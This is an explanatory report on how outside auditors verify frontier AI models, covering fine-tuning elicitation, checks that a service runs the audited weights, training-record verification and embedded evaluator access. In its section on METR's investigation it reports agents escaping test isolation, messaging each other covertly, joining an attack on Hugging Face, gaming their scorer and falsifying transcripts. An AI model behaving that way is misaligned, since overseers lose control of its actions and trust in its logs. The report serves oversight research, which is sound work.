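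### Worst-case fine-tuning of an open model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a claim about the upper limit of its abilities has to cover what other people could train it to do. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see whether a malicious user could push it past the danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy. Jang and colleagues describe the approach as based on reinforcement learning.

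METR (2025) reviewed the method but didn't run the experiments or assess the model's overall abilities. OpenAI gave METR a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted. METR's table lists eight, including five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests.

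Several of the recommendations address weaknesses that would affect any claim about the upper limit of a model's ability. METR asked OpenAI to report how often the model failed because it refused and how often because it lacked the ability. It asked for graphs of scores against the amount of computation the model could do per question, which would show whether scores were still rising. It also asked for training data closer to one biology test. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, so the fourth mattered a great deal.

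METR was least satisfied with the thresholds. OpenAI told METR it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Without knowing the threshold, an outside reviewer can judge whether the developer tried hard to raise the score, but not whether the score is low enough.

A review like this needs almost no computing power, so a small auditor could contribute to a test that only a large laboratory can run. But the auditor has to trust the developer's results. OpenAI also required METR's recommendations to be feasible within 14 business days and had the right to approve METR's public account of the review.

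The review also covered only misusers with limited resources. OpenAI's definition of the threat excluded METR's example of a biology start-up that, perhaps with no harmful intent, extensively retrains the model and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

### A ceiling for a stated amount of effort

Someone misusing a model can use more resources than the auditor did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this as a weakness in the argument that a model is safe because its developer tried to misuse it and failed. The paper suggests giving testers advantages that an attacker wouldn't have, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or weaker safeguards to overcome.

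Whether this is enough depends on who might misuse the model. Redwood Research compares a red team of 100 full-time contractors with the terrorists who might act alone. The team is probably larger and more skilled than all of those terrorists combined, but it wouldn't outmatch the whole community of people who work on open models.

A misuser may have far more computing power than the auditor. At $2.95 per H100-hour, $1 million buys about 339,000 GPU-hours, or 126 times the reference budget. That is enough to train all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model on more than a trillion tokens. Training on that scale could teach the model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones, so what the model was concealing would no longer matter much.

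Misusers of open models also have more time to benefit from better elicitation methods, which evaluators can't fully anticipate. The first evaluators of GPT-4 Turbo's hacking ability, for example, had no way to know how much its score would later rise with better supporting software. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat its tests whenever someone publishes a better method, and restrict the model if the tests reveal more dangerous ability, but no developer can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

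A ceiling claim should therefore state how much effort it covers: the number and quality of demonstrations, the type of fine-tuning, the GPU-hours, the tools, and the amount of skilled labor. An auditor with one server can easily disprove a claim such as "the model scores below 50% even after fine-tuning on ten expert answers", since a single run above 50% is enough. If no run scores above 50%, the auditor has confirmed the claim only for the methods they tried.

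The auditor can learn more by measuring the score after different amounts of fine-tuning. Suppose it is 30% after 10 GPU-hours, 38% after 100 and 46% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds 8 points, so the misuser with 339,000 GPU-hours would reach about 66% if the trend continued. The score might level off sooner, or a new method might raise it much faster. But the auditor's result of 46% would not be enough to support a developer's claim that the model cannot score above 50%.

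## Checking which model is deployed and how it was trained

Sampling, probes and fine-tuning give an auditor evidence about the weights on the auditor's own server, but users may be getting something else. The company that serves the model might have moved to a later version, compressed the weights to save money, or sent some requests to a cheaper model. It might also run the audited weights with a different system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation) or without the filters that the developer described. To check a claim that the deployed model is the audited one, the auditor needs evidence that links the weights to the service.

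### What a hash settles

If a developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the weights before an audit, anyone who has the files can check whether the developer has swapped them since, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. People who use the model only through an interface can't make this check, since they don't have the files.

Even people who download a model often run a 4-bit copy made by a third party instead of the file the developer released. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of such copies in GGUF, a popular format. None recorded enough about how the publisher made the copies for someone else to reproduce them exactly. A publisher can sign a copy to show who released it, but the signature doesn't show that the copy came from the audited weights.

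This is mostly a record-keeping problem. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four collections. They matched seven of them bit for bit on one type of processor, after working out two settings that the publishers had left out. If publishers recorded these settings, an auditor could repeat the compression and compare hashes.

### Comparing a service with the weights

An auditor who has the weights can generate replies locally and compare them with the replies that users get. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to the reference weights, several times each, and counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token or character. If A is the average count over many pairs, the test calculates

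difference = A(reference, reference) + A(service, service) − 2 × A(reference, service)

Suppose two replies from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but a reply from the service and one from the reference weights agree at only 10. The difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If both sources had the same distribution of replies, the difference would be close to zero. To find out how large the difference can get by chance, the auditor repeats the calculation many times with both sets of replies drawn from the reference weights.

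With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test detected compression or watermarking in a median of 77.4% of trials. It usually also detected light fine-tuning, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, a provider whose services all passed.

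A failed test doesn't reveal the cause. The provider may have compressed the model, added a watermark or made a software mistake. The size of the difference partly indicates how much it matters. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Without the weights, an auditor can compare a service's replies with its earlier ones, or a reseller's replies with those of the official service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the second comparison for unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Of 24 model offerings from three resellers, 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's service and about 37% through the resellers. Such comparisons can reveal that a reseller has substituted another model, but they can't show whether the official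 service runs the model that an auditor examined.

### Honest differences between servers

Two honest servers can give different replies to the same prompt, even with the same weights and no deliberate randomness. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. The order depends on the type of chip and on how many other users' requests the server is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always chose its most likely token.

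Karvonen and colleagues avoid most of this problem by sharing the random seed, the number that determines a server's random choices. The auditor runs the service's reply through the reference weights and checks whether the same seed would have led to the same tokens. More than 98% of tokens match when the server runs the model as claimed. The test could identify a model compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes took more text to detect. When the server stored the model's working memory at 8 bits, for example, detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. An auditor with one server can easily process that much text.

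Most providers' interfaces return only text, though, and the auditor may not know their settings. An auditor can ask for replies at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, so no seed is needed. But a provider could run the correct model only for those requests.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests ordinary text replies from providers whose settings are unknown. The auditor calculates how surprising each reply is to the reference model, using the negative logarithms of its token probabilities:

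z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If a reply has an expected surprise of 150, a standard deviation of 10 and an actual surprise of 185, its z is (185 − 150) / 10 = 3.5. Legitimate changes in settings, such as a higher temperature, tend to shift z for the whole batch, so the auditor first adjusts the reference model's temperature until the average z is close to zero. If the provider has substituted another model, some replies tend to remain very surprising after this adjustment, so the auditor counts those with z above 3. The auditor sets the allowed number of such replies by running the reference model with 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings.

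An audit of 200 requests cost under $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight GPU-minutes. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a provider substituted another model in 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the company's comparison, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected 10% substitution when it had to allow for the same range of honest settings.

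The weakest result is probably the most relevant to a safety audit. With default settings and one provider's copy of the previous release as the substitute, *API-TAIL* never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. The experiments did not include a lightly fine-tuned version of the audited model, such as one with weaker refusals, which could be even harder to distinguish. The test is also designed not to flag a changed system prompt or 8-bit weights. This is reasonable for a customer checking that they got the model they paid for, but either change could affect a safety result.

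### Providers that switch models

A provider can also choose which requests to divert. If it sends one request in 1,000 to another model, a batch of 200 replies has only an 18% chance of containing a substituted one. If it recognises the auditor's account, it can serve the audited model to that account and a different model to everyone else.

*Trust from afar* tested several kinds of alteration to GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Detection depended more on the choice of prompts than on the kind of alteration. One server switched models to pass tests made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed test exposed it. A backdoored copy passed every ordinary test and failed on the first query designed around its trigger. A real auditor would not know the trigger. The paper concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out switching models during an audit.

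Auditors can make switching harder by collecting replies through ordinary customers' accounts. *API-TAIL* needs only the prompts and the text of the replies, so customers could supply them afterwards. But a good result covers only the period when the customers used the service.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside and signs the hash with a secret key. This process, called remote attestation, lets a user elsewhere check the signature against the manufacturer's public key and learn what software is running.

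Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to link an audit to later use of the model. The developer loads the weights and the auditor loads the tests, and neither has to show the other what it loaded. The enclave then runs the tests and issues a signed record containing the result and the hashes of the model and the tests. Later, an enclave that serves the model signs each reply together with the model's hash and the audit result. The same method could cover a system prompt or a filter if the developer includes it in the software that the chip hashes.

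Their prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model without a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Newer GPUs can be part of an enclave, which removes most of that cost. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of speed on H100s. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200s with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid both work for a company called Confidential.ai. They measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

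Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted secret keys by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory. Someone with these keys can run a model outside the enclave while appearing to run it inside. In an audit, the people with physical access may well work for the company whose claim is being checked, so someone independent would have to guard or inspect the machines.

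### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a code that works like a hash. With each reply, it sends a proof that weights matching the commitment produce that reply to the user's prompt. An auditor who has examined the weights can check that the commitment matches them, and users can then check replies long after the audit. The checks rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, not on trust in the provider or a chip manufacturer.

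Making the proofs takes a lot of computation. Karvonen and colleagues collected figures for two earlier systems, ZKTorch and zkLLM. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, report a much faster system, although several of them work for Lagrange Labs, a company that helped develop it.

| System | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token |
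| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per run of the model, after 986 seconds to make the commitment |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | about 0.3 seconds per token |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | about 0.7 seconds per token |

At zkLLM's speed, proving a reply of 2,000 tokens one token at a time would take more than 18 days. DeepProve would take about 23 minutes for Gemma 3, and checking its proofs takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. The ordinary GPU in Schnabl and colleagues' experiment generated 202 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model, or a 2,000-token reply in about 10 seconds. A provider could reduce the total proving time by committing to all its replies and proving only a random sample that the auditor picks afterwards.

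A proof covers only what its statement specifies. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof over secret weights doesn't show how much computation the provider did.

An auditor who has the weights and a seed doesn't need a proof that the model produced a particular reply, because running the model again takes much less compute. Proofs are more useful to people who will never have the weights.

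### What weights show about training data

A model's weights don't include a record of how the developer trained it, but they do retain some of the training text. Suppose a hospital put a random 20-digit number in a patient's record before the developer trained the model. If the model reproduces the number, the developer almost certainly trained it on that record or a copy, because a random guess would have a 1 in 10^20 chance of being right.

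The auditor can detect much weaker memorization with log-probabilities. Most models would never write the number unprompted, but a model trained on it may still give it a slightly higher probability than other numbers. The auditor generates 999 other random numbers of the same length, puts each in the same document, and ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model gives them. If the model wasn't trained on the real number, that number has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The test takes 1,000 short runs of the model, which use almost none of the reference budget.

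Ordinary text makes a worse test because the auditor can't create equally plausible alternatives. A news article might get a high probability because its wording is predictable or because other websites quoted it.

To learn about the fine-tuning data, the auditor can also compare the model's weights with those of the base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues found with their control models that a phrase can stand out just because it was in the fine-tuning data. This complicates a search for backdoors but helps an auditor who wants to know what the data contained.

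These tests can disprove a claim such as "the training text contained no private medical records", but they can't confirm it. A model can learn from a document without memorizing any of it word for word. The auditor also has to know what to look for, which in this example might require access to private medical records.

### Descent from another model

A developer might claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy of someone else's. An auditor who has both sets of weights can check this by calculating the correlation between corresponding matrices. Training starts from random weights, so the weights of two separately trained models should be almost uncorrelated. For two unrelated random matrices with 67 million entries each, the correlation would typically be about 1/√67,000,000, or 0.00012. Even a correlation of 0.01 would be about 80 times that. Real weights aren't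 purely random, so the auditor should also calculate the correlation for pairs of models known to be unrelated, for comparison.

Someone who wants to hide the copying can reorder the model's internal units, which changes the position of every weight but not the model's replies. The auditor then has to match the two models' units before comparing their weights, or use quantities that reordering doesn't affect, such as the singular values of each matrix. More sophisticated changes would take more work to undo, and enough further training could erase the resemblance.

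A developer can also train a new model on another model's replies. This test would not detect that if the new model started from its own random weights. The auditor could still compare how the two models write, but similar writing is much weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually produced similar text, which they attribute to shared training data, but two unrelated companies could also have used much of the same data.

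### Training compute and training records

Training compute is usually estimated as 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. An auditor can count the parameters in the weights but can't read the number of training tokens from the files. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the European Union's AI Act has a threshold of about 10^25 operations and that enforcement relies on developers' own reports. A 70-billion-parameter model reaches that threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. If the developer reported 15 trillion, the auditor couldn't tell from the files whether the report was true.

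An auditor with one server can't retrain the whole model, but with good records they could repeat a random sample of the training steps. If each step used 4 million tokens, repeating one would take

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^6) = 1.7 × 10^18 operations

or about 1.2 GPU-hours. If the developer had falsified 1% of the steps, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Those 300 steps would take about 350 GPU-hours, which is well within the reference budget, although the auditor would need a second server for the memory.

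Storage is a bigger obstacle. To repeat a step, the auditor needs the exact state of the training program at that point, including Adam's running averages. Each state takes up about 840 GB, and training on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.75 million steps. No developer will store all of those states. A developer could save one every 1,000 steps, but then the auditor might have to repeat hundreds of steps to reach the one they picked. Fine-tuning is shorter, which makes this easier. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a system in which a provider commits to records of its fine-tuning and the auditor checks a random sample.

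Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the auditor check the training while it is happening. Before training starts, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and the model's design. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results and keeps the weights from recent steps. Storing the weights from 100 steps of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 81 TB. The auditor picks steps at random, and the developer repeats the calculation for those steps and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the published hashes.

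The auditor also installs devices that record the traffic between the developer's machines. Otherwise all the evidence would come from the developer, who could invent consistent records of training that never happened.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the developer's costs, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million training run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips add numbers in the same order every time, which slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2%. The auditor would need little computing power but would need access to the data centre. Nobody has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, which many leading models use.

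*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates proofs of entire training runs, but only for small image classifiers and recommendation systems. The developer commits to the dataset, proves that training on it produced the weights, and can then prove answers to questions about the data, such as whether it contains a particular copyrighted work. Audits cost as little as $10 for a recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier, and checking each proof took about 10 milliseconds. Unlike a test for memorised text, this method can confirm that a specific item was not in the data. The method doesn't protect against a developer who puts poisoned examples in the dataset before committing to it.

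Training inside an enclave may be the most practical option for large models in the near future. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% when they trained models with about 40 billion parameters on eight B200s, but they did not test training across many machines, which the largest models require. If the chip also signed a record of the training program and the data, an auditor could check the record without repeating the training, though an attacker with physical access could still forge it.

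Even a perfect record covers only the training the developer declares. A developer could train a second model on other chips, use it to write training data for the first, and leave that compute out of the total. To detect this, the auditor would need an independent account of where the developer's chips are and what they are running.

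## What outside evaluators have received and reported

Outside evaluators of the leading closed models have rarely worked with the weights. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that developers often limited evaluators to sending prompts and reading replies, sometimes with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). Since then, some companies have let evaluators into their offices and shown them internal documents, training records and unreleased models. These evaluators learn far more about the company than an auditor with only API access can, but most still examine the model itself by prompting it.

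### Testing in the last days before release

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints (versions saved during development) of its models. For GPT-5, the outside tests covered hacking, planning laboratory work, deception, and how long the model could work on its own.

Outside evaluators often have little time for such tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now got days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several teams often had to share one API connection and quickly reached its usage cap.

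The cap matters more for tests with longer runs. Suppose a connection accepts a million tokens a minute and four teams share it equally. In five days, each team can use 1.8 billion tokens. That is enough for more than 15,000 agent runs of 115,000 tokens, but only 180 runs of 10 million tokens. Even if none of the 180 runs failed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about one in 60.

A short window also leaves little time to design a test for the particular model or to repeat one that went wrong. Waiting for release doesn't solve this, because the filters on the public service can hide what the model is able to do.

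Some tests have also become too expensive for small evaluators. A developer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that it would have to buy knowledge of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. One flaw would cost about three to five times the reference budget.

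Apollo Research thinks more time before release would not be enough. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. It also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, as a limitation.

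Events in July 2026 support the point about internal use. On 26 June, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Updates*. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo also examined the model for deception and sabotage. Less than two weeks after METR's summary, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model broke out of one of OpenAI's own tests.

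### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them managed to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were trying to fool the program that scored them.

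METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed public account of what outsiders received after such an incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed with the company on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the incident.

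The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. METR therefore reported what the agents had done but made no claim about whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

The investigators received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought. They also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the unreleased model, which had produced 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest dataset. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

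This limited what the investigators could conclude about causes. With a working copy of the model, they could have rerun it in the same situation with one instruction changed and checked whether it still joined the attack. Without one, they had to rely on the agents' written reasoning. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data.

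Computing power was plentiful by comparison. METR estimates that the team used about $400,000 of free API credits, about 22 times the reference budget. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At that limit, the team could use the 1.8 billion tokens in the shared-connection example in four and a half minutes.

The team needed it because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged 5 million tokens, reading all 1,300 once with a 70-billion-parameter model would take the reference server about a quarter of its two weeks. But the investigators searched the same material for many different things. They left most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Much of this work used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident.

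In one search, the investigators looked for falsified records. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found this in 96 transcripts, about 7%, but missed a case involving the agent that had started the message board. They think the true share is somewhat higher, and they could not rule out larger falsifications that were harder to see. An auditor who works from a company's logs has to consider that agents may have falsified them, even when the company is honest.

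The investigators' conclusions also depended on which records OpenAI selected. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third and last visit, OpenAI added the set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team then substantially revised its report. For example, it had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only on the last visit that it was an agent's name.

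### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. The evaluators would work inside the companies and could follow a model throughout its training instead of receiving it only once training ends.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" on 15 October, beginning with a METR team. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). "Employee-like" access may not include reading activations or fine-tuning a model, since a company can limit which of its own employees do either.

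OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's part is the broadest in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims the team will assess:

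- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it in internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are hard to confirm. In principle, someone could check the claim that models have not attempted subversion by reading the whole record, since it is finite. But the record is enormous, and the July incident showed that agents can alter parts of it. The claim about strong tests depends on how strong the tests were, just as a claim about the limit of a model's capabilities depends on how much effort went into eliciting them.

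METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

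Other researchers made the same complaint. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values talking to employees because they can point out what an evaluator has missed. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

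### Who can examine a model's internals, and who pays

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only one of the four whose assignment centres on model internals. Its researchers will use their own software to analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models during training. Goodfire plans to publish findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

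The terms he quotes for the other groups contain less about model internals. Apollo will have access to selected models, checkpoints and training data, along with "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". METR will be able to sample from checkpoints, read transcripts and monitoring records, and run elicitation experiments. These experiments could include fine-tuning, but sampling needs only an interface. Transluce will have access to a handful of models with raw chains of thought, and can use some of its own tests and software on them. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

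OpenAI pays for the computing in most of these arrangements. Transluce takes no fee but lets OpenAI cover its compute, and METR had a similar arrangement for the July incident. This relieves small auditors of their usual shortage of compute, but every experiment then depends on the company being audited. METR could not easily have paid for the compute itself. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but at the rate it used credits at OpenAI, that sum would pay for about three years of a single investigation, with nothing left for salaries.

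Anthropic pays one of its evaluators directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

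The table sets out the main cases. The last column lists what the evaluators did not examine, could not publish or declined to confirm.

| Evaluation | Access and compute | Question or claim | Not covered or not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face incident, six days | 1,300 transcripts, the message board, nine researchers; about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI | What the agents did and why | Origins in training, OpenAI's safeguards and its fixes |
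| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, checkpoints and training data; OpenAI provides compute | Four claims about subversion | What employees say, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI, first phase | Sampling from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Other training runs |
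| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models with raw chains of thought; OpenAI pays for compute | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Results on internal-only models, which Transluce can't publish |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, through Goodfire's software | Problems that arise during training | An independent verdict is not the main aim |

None of these arrangements matches the weight-access regime. OpenAI's evaluators work in a secure environment at its offices, so they do not leave with a copy of the model, but they see training data and internal records that someone with only the weights would not have.

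### Government tests of open models

Evaluators of open models can download the weights without asking the developer, test for as long as they like and publish everything they find. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI has since evaluated other Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi.

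CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

These tests consist of prompts and replies, so an auditor with API access could have run them. They show that a behavior occurs in the models as DeepSeek published them, and how often. They are less informative about misuse than worst-case fine-tuning like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, because anyone who downloads the weights can train away the refusals.

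A small auditor could repeat much of this work. R1-0528 has 671 billion parameters, slightly too many to fit on the reference server at 8 bits each, so the auditor would need a 4-bit copy or a server with eight H200s. The model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the auditor would probably be limited less by computing power than by the staff time needed to set up 19 benchmarks and check the results.

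Outsiders can't rerun the private benchmarks that CAISI built, but they can test its main findings on the same weights. That check is useful because CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and was comparing foreign models with American ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can check METR's account of the July incident in this way.

### What changed evaluators' conclusions

There is too little public evidence to tell how often white-box methods have changed a published conclusion about a closed model. Few outside evaluators have been able to use these methods, and Goodfire's work at OpenAI has only begun. The evidence is clearer on why evaluators have disagreed with a company.

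In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its employees, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

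METR wrote that, given only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. None of this required the weights, and an outsider with API access and the survey data could have made most of the same objections.

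METR disagreed with more of Anthropic's next report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data.

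Evaluators have also found faults in safeguards without examining the model's internals. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities that an auditor with only the weights could not have found.

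In these cases, evaluators of closed models seem to have gained most from records and from contact with the company's systems and staff, though that may only reflect what the companies gave them. Anthropic's own researchers traced the Russian replies in Claude Opus 4.6 by reading activations and searching the training data, and an outside team that could do the same might make similar discoveries.

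### Redaction and selection

Companies that share confidential information usually keep the right to remove it from the published report, and how much they have removed varies widely. METR's published evaluation of GPT-5 omits some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some details of a checklist. Sato, a METR employee, said these removals did not affect its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from what it noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

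For the July incident, OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and said that nothing else important was missing, except where it noted otherwise.

The largest cuts were to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so readers had good reason to want to see it.

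The evaluators with the deepest access may therefore produce the reports that readers can check least. Anyone can repeat a benchmark on a released model, at least roughly, but readers of the October assessment have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. They can at least find out how much is missing. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

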